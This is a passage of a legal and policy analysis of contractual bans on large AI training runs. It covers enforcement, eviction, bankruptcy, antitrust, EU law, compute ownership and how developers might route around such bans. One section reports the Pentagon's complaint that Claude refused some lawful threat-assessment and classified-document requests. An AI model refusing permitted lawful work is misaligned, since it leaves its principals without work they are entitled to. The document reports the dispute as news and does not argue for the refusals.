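People outside the contract usually can't enforce a training ban, even if they care about it more than the operator does. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a water company had promised a city to keep its fire hydrants supplied. A warehouse burned down after the pressure failed, and New York's highest court wouldn't let the owner sue on the contract, even though protecting buildings from fire was an obvious purpose of it. The company hadn't agreed to be liable to every resident.

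A safety charity that read about a ban in a public filing would be in much the same position as the warehouse owner. The operator and customer could give a named outsider the right to sue. If they don't, they can agree to drop the ban, or the operator can ignore a breach.

Many contracts protect an operator that ignores a breach and later changes its mind. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, for example, failing to enforce a right doesn't waive it. But years of knowingly hosting forbidden runs would make it harder to convince a judge that the next one was an emergency.

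### Evicting a tenant and recovering leased chips

A landlord that wants to evict a tenant normally has to end the lease and then win possession in court. In New York, a commercial tenant that receives notice of a breach can slow this down by asking for a *Yellowstone injunction*, named after a 1968 case. The injunction pauses the tenant's deadline for fixing the breach while a court decides whether the tenant broke the lease, provided the tenant is willing and able to fix the problem. A developer that disputed the size of its run could keep the building in the meantime, although the landlord could ask the judge to forbid large runs as a condition of the injunction.

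In England, a landlord that wants to retake premises because a business tenant has breached the lease must first serve a notice that identifies the breach and gives the tenant reasonable time to remedy it, if it can be remedied. The landlord may then be able to re-enter without a court order if it does so peacefully, but that is hard in a data centre with guards and engineers on duty all night. Even after re-entry, the tenant can ask the court to restore the lease.

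Eviction is also a clumsy way to stop one training run. If Applied Digital evicted CoreWeave from Ellendale, it would cut off every customer there and lose its main tenant. It would do better to keep the lease and seek an injunction against the forbidden run.

A supplier that leases out chips may be able to act much faster. Under the commercial code that nearly all American states have adopted, a lessor can repossess business equipment after a serious default without going to court, provided it does not breach the peace. It may also disable the equipment without removing it. The lease should state that exceeding the training limit triggers these rights, because otherwise the supplier would first have to show that the default was serious enough.

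### When the customer goes bankrupt

A customer's bankruptcy can delay termination even when the contract has a well-drafted termination clause. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an *automatic stay* immediately stops most creditors from suing it or taking its property. Its contracts and leases count as property, so an operator that ended one without the court's permission would probably violate the stay, and suspending the service could violate it too.

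CoreWeave's contract lets either party terminate if the other becomes the subject of a bankruptcy petition. American bankruptcy law generally makes such a clause unenforceable once a customer has filed. The customer can then take months to decide whether to keep the contract. If it does, it must normally fix its past breaches and show that it can meet its future obligations. It must also keep the whole contract, so it can't keep using the chips while dropping the ban on training. The same applies to a buyer that takes over the contract.

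An operator is in a much better position if it ended the contract before the customer filed for bankruptcy, because the filing doesn't revive the contract. If the customer files during its cure period, it can get at least 60 days from the filing to cure the breach. The 200,000-chip cluster could perform another 4×10^26 FLOP in that time, if the customer could still pay for the electricity and staff.

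The operator can ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay, and the judge can act very quickly to prevent irreparable damage. English law has had a similar restriction since 2020. When a company enters a formal insolvency procedure, its suppliers of goods and services generally can't terminate because of the insolvency or an earlier breach. They can still terminate for a new breach, such as a forbidden run that starts after the procedure begins.

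The automatic stay in American bankruptcy law has an exception for government agencies enforcing public safety laws. If a statute limited training runs, a regulator could usually order a bankrupt developer to stop without first asking the bankruptcy court, while a private operator enforcing the same limit by contract would need the court's permission.

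## When the law limits an operator's freedom to refuse

A single operator can usually ban large training runs without breaking American antitrust law. If several operators agree on the same ban, the developers they turn away could sue them for triple damages, even if the operators believe such runs are dangerous.

### One operator acting alone

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. An operator that decides by itself whom to serve, as the *Colgate* rule allows, has made no agreement with its competitors, so its main legal risk under the Act is the monopoly rule, and only if it has a monopoly or is close to one.

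Antitrust law rarely requires even a monopolist to serve a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a separate statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rival phone companies, and a rival's customer accused Verizon of deliberately filling the rivals' orders badly. The Supreme Court held that this didn't violate antitrust law, even if it violated the sharing statute. It reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set the terms.

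The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which seemed willing to lose money to hurt its rival. A cloud provider might be in a similar position if it controlled nearly all the large clusters, had long hosted a developer whose models compete with its own, and then refused the developer's offer to pay the standard price.

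American courts seldom find a monopoly below half the market, and no cloud provider seems to control that much. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, would have more reason to worry about a monopoly claim if it put a training limit in its licences. California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

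EU law is stricter with large companies. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and a company can be dominant with a market share of about 40 per cent. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's highest court held that a dominant newspaper group had to let a small rival use its home-delivery network only if the rival couldn't do without it. *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025) concerned Google's refusal to let a charging-station app run on its car-screen software. In that case, the court didn't apply the *Bronner* test to a platform that its owner had developed for other companies to use.

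Cloud providers build their clusters for other companies to use, so a dominant provider in the EU might have to justify a training ban. The court accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal, but it didn't consider dangers to the wider public. The provider would have a better case if the ban also applied to its own models. The European Commission can also act before a case ends. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI, which concerns terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

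### Several operators acting together

Suppose the five largest cloud providers sign a pledge not to host any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Antitrust lawyers call a joint refusal to deal a *group boycott*. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop claimed that a nearby chain store had got manufacturers and distributors to stop supplying the shop. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott would be illegal *per se*, meaning the companies couldn't defend it by showing that it was reasonable or did little harm.

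The court narrowed this rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Automatic condemnation now mostly applies when the companies have market power or control something their victim needs to compete. Courts judge other boycotts under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The five providers would jointly control much of the computing that frontier developers rent, and some of them train competing models. A court could also treat their pledge as an agreement to restrict output, which is often illegal per se.

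Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for it. The cloud providers would be making much the same argument if they said that competition would push one of them to host a dangerous run.

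*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is even closer to the pledge, because the companies accused were also suppliers. A manufacturer claimed that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its gas burner based on tests that weren't objective, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because the association's safety tests weren't enough to have it dismissed.

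Some antitrust specialists think cooperation on AI safety is already legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Clubic also quotes John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge, who thinks the AI companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He says they could have proposed joint safety protocols, with any delay as a side effect.

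Cloud providers could apply Bergmayer's advice by agreeing on a way to count FLOP and letting each company decide whether to set a limit. Courts have generally accepted industry safety standards if competitors don't control the process and nobody has to follow the result. A pledge to refuse customers would be much riskier.

Operators can also adopt identical bans without agreeing to. If a charity publishes a model clause and each provider adopts it for its own reasons, the similar wording alone doesn't prove a conspiracy. Parler, for example, accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter but had no evidence that they had acted together. The providers would face more legal risk if each told the charity it would adopt the clause only if the others did. They may, however, jointly lobby for a law against large runs, because antitrust law doesn't cover genuine petitions to the government.

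### The EU exemption

Article 101 of the EU treaty also forbids anticompetitive agreements, but Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market.

The Commission applied this exemption in 1999 to washing-machine makers that had agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The cloud providers could similarly argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is worth more than the training they would refuse. Everyone who uses AI would share that benefit, but the providers would have to prove it was likely, which is much harder than measuring a washing machine's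 electricity use.

The providers would have a better argument on necessity. If one provider alone bans large runs, its customers can move to another, so the ban may work only if the main providers adopt it together. This argument has some chance in the EU, but an American court might reject it as another complaint about competition. Even in the EU, the providers can't rely on approval in advance, because since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new questions.

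The exemption doesn't cover every agreement about a socially useful technology. According to Clubic, the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond what the law required. Operators should therefore agree only on minimum safety standards and leave each company free to exceed them.

### What the calls for pacing produced

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down together and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion. OpenAI said it didn't need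 a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). In 2024, the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies currently have little guidance. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

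No guidance on pacing agreements or waiver for them was known to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but it covers how companies should use AI and comply with existing law (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A private plaintiff could sue regardless, and Legal 500 reports that a lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress.

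The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, goes much further than Amodei's request. It would exempt agreements made for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing certain AI risks by delaying or limiting AI development, including training. The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The exemption isn't limited to developers, so it could cover operators that agree not to host large training runs.

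The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists boycotts among the conduct that would remain illegal. But the bill excludes boycotts only from its protection for sharing information and assistance, not from its protection for agreements to limit training. Under this wording, five cloud providers could try to use the exemption for their pledge. They would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if anyone sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A provider whose own models benefited from the pledge might struggle to prove this.

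Even then, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. It might argue, for example, that the pledge would push developers towards less careful operators abroad. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports the bill, arguing that agency guidance alone wouldn't protect companies from private or state lawsuits. The article was written by people who had helped develop the proposal.

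The AI antitrust exemption wasn't law in mid-November 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the bill still contains it. The bill hadn't passed by 17 November and faced an uncertain future, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

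### Whether a cloud is a common carrier

A *common carrier*, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve everyone who pays a reasonable price. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2021 that legislatures might treat some digital platforms similarly. A developer could argue that cloud providers are now just as important and shouldn't be able to refuse it service.

The argument that cloud providers are common carriers would probably fail under current law. American courts ask whether a business offers to carry goods or messages for the public indiscriminately, or decides case by case whom to serve. CoreWeave clearly decides case by case, at least in its negotiated contracts with Meta and OpenAI. AWS's standard terms look more like an offer to the public, but AWS mainly sells computing, not carriage. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that even home internet providers weren't common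 carriers under federal communications law. Even if cloud providers were common carriers, they could set reasonable rules, so a cap that applied to every customer might survive.

Electricity is different because utilities generally must serve the public without unfair discrimination. If the City of Denton used its role as an electricity supplier to punish a tenant for training AI, the tenant could object that the city had treated it differently from other large users. The city would have a better chance of enforcing a ban on AI training if the ban were a term of the lease.

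### EU rules for cloud providers

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. A customer can normally start switching on no more than two months' notice, and the provider must then help it move its data, usually within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch. A provider can still cap training under these rules, but it can't withhold the customer's data, which probably includes its model weights, to stop it from moving a run that exceeds the cap elsewhere. The switching rules cover on-demand computing services, so they don't apply to a landlord or to ordinary colocation.

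The Digital Services Act applies to companies that store information for customers, including many cloud providers. Article 14 requires them to explain any restrictions on the information customers provide, and to enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" with due regard for fundamental rights. Those rights include freedom of expression, and a developer might also rely on the freedoms to do scientific research and run a business.

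Article 14 may not cover a training cap, because the cap restricts computation rather than information. A developer could respond that its training data and weights are information stored with the provider. Even if a court agreed, the provider could keep the cap by applying it fairly. Article 17 might also require the provider to give reasons for a suspension. The sample suspension clause, with its independent expert, would probably meet both requirements.

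### Montana's right to compute

Despite its broad title, Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits only government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A private landlord or cloud provider in Montana can therefore still ban large training runs.

A developer might argue that if a Montana court enforced the ban, the government would be restricting the developer's computing. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a state violated the Constitution when its courts enforced private covenants against selling homes to Black buyers. But courts have rarely applied that reasoning outside race discrimination and would probably not extend it to a limit on FLOP.

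The Act matters more when the operator is a public body. If a Montana city leased land for a data centre and banned large runs in the lease, the tenant could claim that the ban was a government restriction. The city could reply that the tenant had agreed to the lease and remained free to compute elsewhere. Right-to-compute laws in other states may be worded differently, so an operator should check whom they bind.

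### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government can also press a company to drop a private use restriction. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In February 2026, the government declared Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products.

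Anthropic argued that AI wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that the government was punishing the company for its views. The Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task. According to the conservative outlet PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

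The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under the narrower statute, which focuses on sabotage and other malicious acts. She found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, didn't think the statute covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation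 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. After the decision, Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review, and Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to a cloud provider, since the broader statute expressly covers cloud computing services. The judges worried that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing military tasks, and a provider can cut off a customer's computing more directly. If the Pentagon ran important systems on a cloud whose contract let the provider suspend service over large training runs, it could call that right a supply-chain risk too.

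But a training cap would probably bother the Pentagon less than Anthropic's terms did. It limits how much computing a customer can use to build a model, not what the military can do with the finished one, and the provider could exempt government work. The designation also affects only government business, so it doesn't cancel the provider's terms with private customers, and it might make little difference to a landlord that does no defence work.

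The largest providers have much more to lose. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and three other companies to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any of them might hesitate to adopt a ban that could cost it military contracts.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

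Exclusion from government contracts leaves a company free to keep its terms. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more coercive because it lets the government require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic during the dispute.

These *rated orders* can pass down a supply chain, because a company that receives one must generally use rated orders to buy what it needs to fulfil the original. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with OpenAI for a new model, OpenAI could place one with CoreWeave for the computing. CoreWeave might then have to put that order ahead of its other customers' work, although the Act protects it from damages for doing what the order required.

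The regulations give a cloud provider with a training cap two possible grounds for refusing a rated order: the buyer won't accept the provider's regularly established terms of sale, or the order is for a service the provider doesn't perform. The provider could argue that the cap is one of its usual terms, and that it doesn't sell computing for larger runs. The government would reply that the provider sells exactly this kind of computing and can't avoid the Act by rewriting its terms. Refusing would be a considerable risk, because judges often defer to the government on national security and a wilful refusal is a crime. Congress renews the power to issue these orders for limited periods, so the provider should also check that the power is still in force.

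The same Act might also help operators that want to cooperate with each other. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Operators could ask for a similar agreement on dangerous training runs, but they can't start one without the government.

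### A short test for an operator's lawyer

1. **Did the operator decide alone?** If it made the ban depend on what its competitors would do, it needs antitrust advice before going any further.
2. **Could it be dominant?** A market share above about 40 per cent in the EU, or about half in the United States, calls for a documented reason that doesn't depend on hurting a rival.
3. **Does the ban apply to the operator's own models?** An exception for itself or its partners would make a safety reason much harder to believe.
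4. **Does the operator already owe this customer service?** The duty could come from a contract, a lease renewal or utility law.
5. **Is it a public body?** If so, it should check for a right-to-compute law and for constitutional limits.
6. **Does EU law apply?** A cloud provider should be ready to give reasons for a suspension and let the customer take its data elsewhere.
7. **Is the customer or the operator working for the US military?** The operator should decide in advance how the ban treats government work and rated orders.

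## How well private bans hold against the largest AI developers

An operator's ban only stops developers that depend on that operator. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, but each has so many suppliers that a ban by one operator would mostly just move their training elsewhere.

### Who owns the computing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations per second.

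| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

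By these middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic used just under half of the total, so outside operators supplied roughly half of frontier computing. A ban in a cloud contract can't cover most of the other half. At 40 per cent utilisation, Google DeepMind could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under two days on the chips it was using, without any cloud provider's permission. Nvidia could do little to stop such a run through its software licences. Google owns more AI computing than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes this to TPUs, the chips Google designs itself.

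The division between owners and renters can change. Meta began signing large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so cloud providers may now host some of its training. SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic could move their work

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and it has leased the SB Energy campus for itself.

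Anthropic's suppliers are easier to identify because it published a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. Most of the figures below come from The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes the Nscale deal, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) covers the CoreWeave deal.

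| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion |
| Nscale | About $45 billion over six years |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion |
| CoreWeave | Several billion dollars; exact sum undisclosed |

The largest entry is less than a seventh of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to computing and chips by November. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* suggests how fast a rich developer can add suppliers, though many of these deals are for unfinished data centres.

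A single supplier's ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would be easy to work around. A run of that size needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for about 29 days. That is 6 per cent of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and 8 per cent of what Anthropic was using. If Amazon imposed such a ban, Anthropic could train on Google's chips and use Amazon's to answer customers' queries, which the ban would allow. Anthropic would still use all the capacity it had paid for, and Amazon wouldn't lose any revenue.

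Anthropic has already built some of the software it would need to switch to another supplier's chips. It spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says this makes it less dependent on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Moving a half-finished training run from one type of chip to another would probably still take weeks of engineering.

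The larger a training run is, the harder it is for a developer to replace a provider that refuses to host it. A run of 10^27 FLOP over three months needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents, preferably in one place. Anthropic rents at least two sites of roughly that size. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceX's Colossus 1 has about 300,000. If Amazon and SpaceX both refused, Anthropic might have to split the run or wait for a new site. A cap near the size of the largest current runs is therefore harder to avoid than a cap so low that a developer could exceed it with a small part of its computing supply.

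An operator that cuts off a customer has more leverage than one that only forbids training. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or up to four months of the fees SpaceX was then charging. Replacements may also not be ready in time. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are terminable or depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, and SpaceX can withdraw on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before much of that capacity arrives.

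### How much operators depend on these customers

Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's IPO prospectus. CoreWeave has since become less dependent on one customer by signing contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but these are the companies that a limit on large training runs would affect. It also borrows against particular contracts, and in July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to fund equipment for OpenAI. If it terminated OpenAI's contract over a training run, it would lose the income it needs to repay that loan.

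SpaceX is in a similar position. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX could at least use the chips itself if Anthropic left.

A landlord with one building and one tenant has fewer options. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic's promise to pay lets its landlords finance construction. A landlord that ended such a lease to enforce a ban might default on its own debt.

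Chip suppliers have taken on some of the same risk. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover up to about $43 billion of the loss, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Broadcom would therefore have reason to oppose a lease term that might interrupt Anthropic's business. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that the TPUs Broadcom makes for Google are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies can use them. An owner of Nvidia chips can therefore replace a lost customer more easily.

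Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). A supplier that halted Anthropic's training would lose fees and probably reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic.

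These shareholdings give the suppliers little say over what Anthropic trains. Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that these shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. If Amazon wanted to limit Anthropic's training, it would have to do so as a supplier.

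Some suppliers also sell competing models. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that cloud providers might favour their own products when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### When the developer takes over more of the supply

Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud providers that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies supply the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. It has also begun buying some chips and cooling equipment itself. In September 2026 it reportedly agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of generators, after considering buying only the electricity (Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*).

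This weakens private bans because it removes the cloud provider, the operator best placed to notice a forbidden run and stop it. Anthropic still rents the buildings and many of the chips, but its landlord couldn't even threaten to cut the power if Anthropic supplied its own electricity.

A company that leases chips to Anthropic could still reserve the right to repossess or disable them after a forbidden run. But the company's lenders would probably resist such a term because it might stop Anthropic's payments.

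### Going abroad or splitting the run

An American developer could try to avoid a ban by training in another country, but it would still be in breach if its contract limited training everywhere. If the contract covered only the operator's own machines, the developer would need a foreign supplier with enough capacity and no similar ban.

A developer that moves abroad will often still be using American operators. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Several of them have data centres on other continents. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That is about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Anthropic was using, but it is divided among many companies that have their own uses for it. An American developer would also worry about the security of its weights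 with a Chinese operator, and might need permission from its own government. The more plausible alternative is a new operator in a country that wants AI investment and doesn't care about the ban.

Splitting a run between sites is a better way to get round a ban that counts only the computing in one building or on one plot. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic is now willing to consider data centres as small as 50 megawatts. At the speeds assumed for Ellendale, a site of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. Ten such sites could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time, and none would exceed the limit of 10^26 FLOP in the covenant proposed for Plot A.

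Splitting a training run across sites may leave chips idle while they wait for updates, because the long-distance links between sites are slower than the network inside a building. This is less of a problem in reinforcement learning. A contract that counts all of a model's training would forbid the split run, but the operator could enforce it only if it found out about the run.

### When the same ability takes less computing

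A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP won't always keep out models as capable as those it blocks today. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives a wait of about one and a half to four years. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could train such a model well below the cap long before a 15-year lease ended.

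This is a serious objection if the operator wants to keep a particular dangerous ability off its machines permanently. It matters less if the operator only wants to avoid hosting the most advanced training at any given time. Frontier developers have used more efficient methods to build better models, rather than to train with less computing power. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If its largest runs grow too, a fixed cap will restrict it more each year, while smaller developers catch up with today's leading models without exceeding it.

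### When the parties delete the clause

The operator and its customer can normally remove a ban whenever they both want to, much as Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their compute cap once it became inconvenient. An operator that relies on one customer for a third of its revenue may readily agree if that customer asks.

The parties can make deletion harder by giving an outsider a say:

> [Named body] may enforce the training limit. The parties shall not amend, waive or remove the limit without its written consent.

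English law supports such a clause. Under the 1999 statute on third-party rights, once the outsider has told the party making the promise that it accepts the right, the contracting parties generally can't remove that right without the outsider's consent. Many American courts apply a similar rule once the outsider has accepted the right or relied on it. But the developer would have to agree to the clause, and a developer with eight other suppliers has little apparent reason to. Even if it did agree, it could wait for the contract to expire and sign a new one without the clause.

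Lenders are unlikely to protect the ban. A loan agreement often requires the borrower to get the lender's permission before changing the customer contract that secures the loan. But the lender wants to be repaid, so it would probably be glad to approve removing a clause that could interrupt the customer's payments.

### Where scarcity helps the operator

Most of these ways round a ban need spare chips, buildings or electricity, and all three are in short supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that the industry was "in a huge shortage of the power and labor" it needed. Companies can't easily generate their own electricity either, because orders for gas turbines exceed 100 gigawatts and manufacturers can make only about 60 to 70 gigawatts a year.

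In a shortage, an operator that loses a customer may find another quickly, perhaps at a higher price, while the customer may wait months for a comparable cluster. Revenue figures therefore overstate how much the operator depends on the customer. SpaceX could probably fill Colossus 1 again. A landlord would find it much harder to replace Anthropic if the building were unfinished and the lender had approved the loan because of Anthropic's name.

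A shortage doesn't help an operator that has already signed a long contract without a training limit. A new supplier's ban also matters less to a developer whose existing suppliers have promised it enough chips for several training runs. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026, compared with about 1.4 gigawatts a year earlier.

Operators' bargaining power over the largest developers could grow or shrink. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they had 20 per cent and their supply kept growing a third faster than everyone else's, they would have 40 per cent within two and a half years. They would find it harder to replace a large supplier, but operators would have fewer other customers able to fill a large data centre.

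Smaller developers are in a much weaker position. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. A start-up that has raised a few hundred million dollars could afford one such run, but it couldn't build a data centre, sign 15-year leases with several landlords or negotiate its own acceptable use policy. It would need perhaps 100,000 chips for a month, and few cloud providers could supply them. If the largest providers each had a ban in their standard terms, the start-up might have nowhere to go. (The providers would have to adopt those bans separately to avoid antitrust trouble.)

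A private ban would therefore be most effective against developers that are trying to catch up, and would do little to limit the most capable models in the world. It may still be worthwhile for an operator that doesn't trust a particular customer or wants to inspect that customer's safeguards first.

### What only a statute can do

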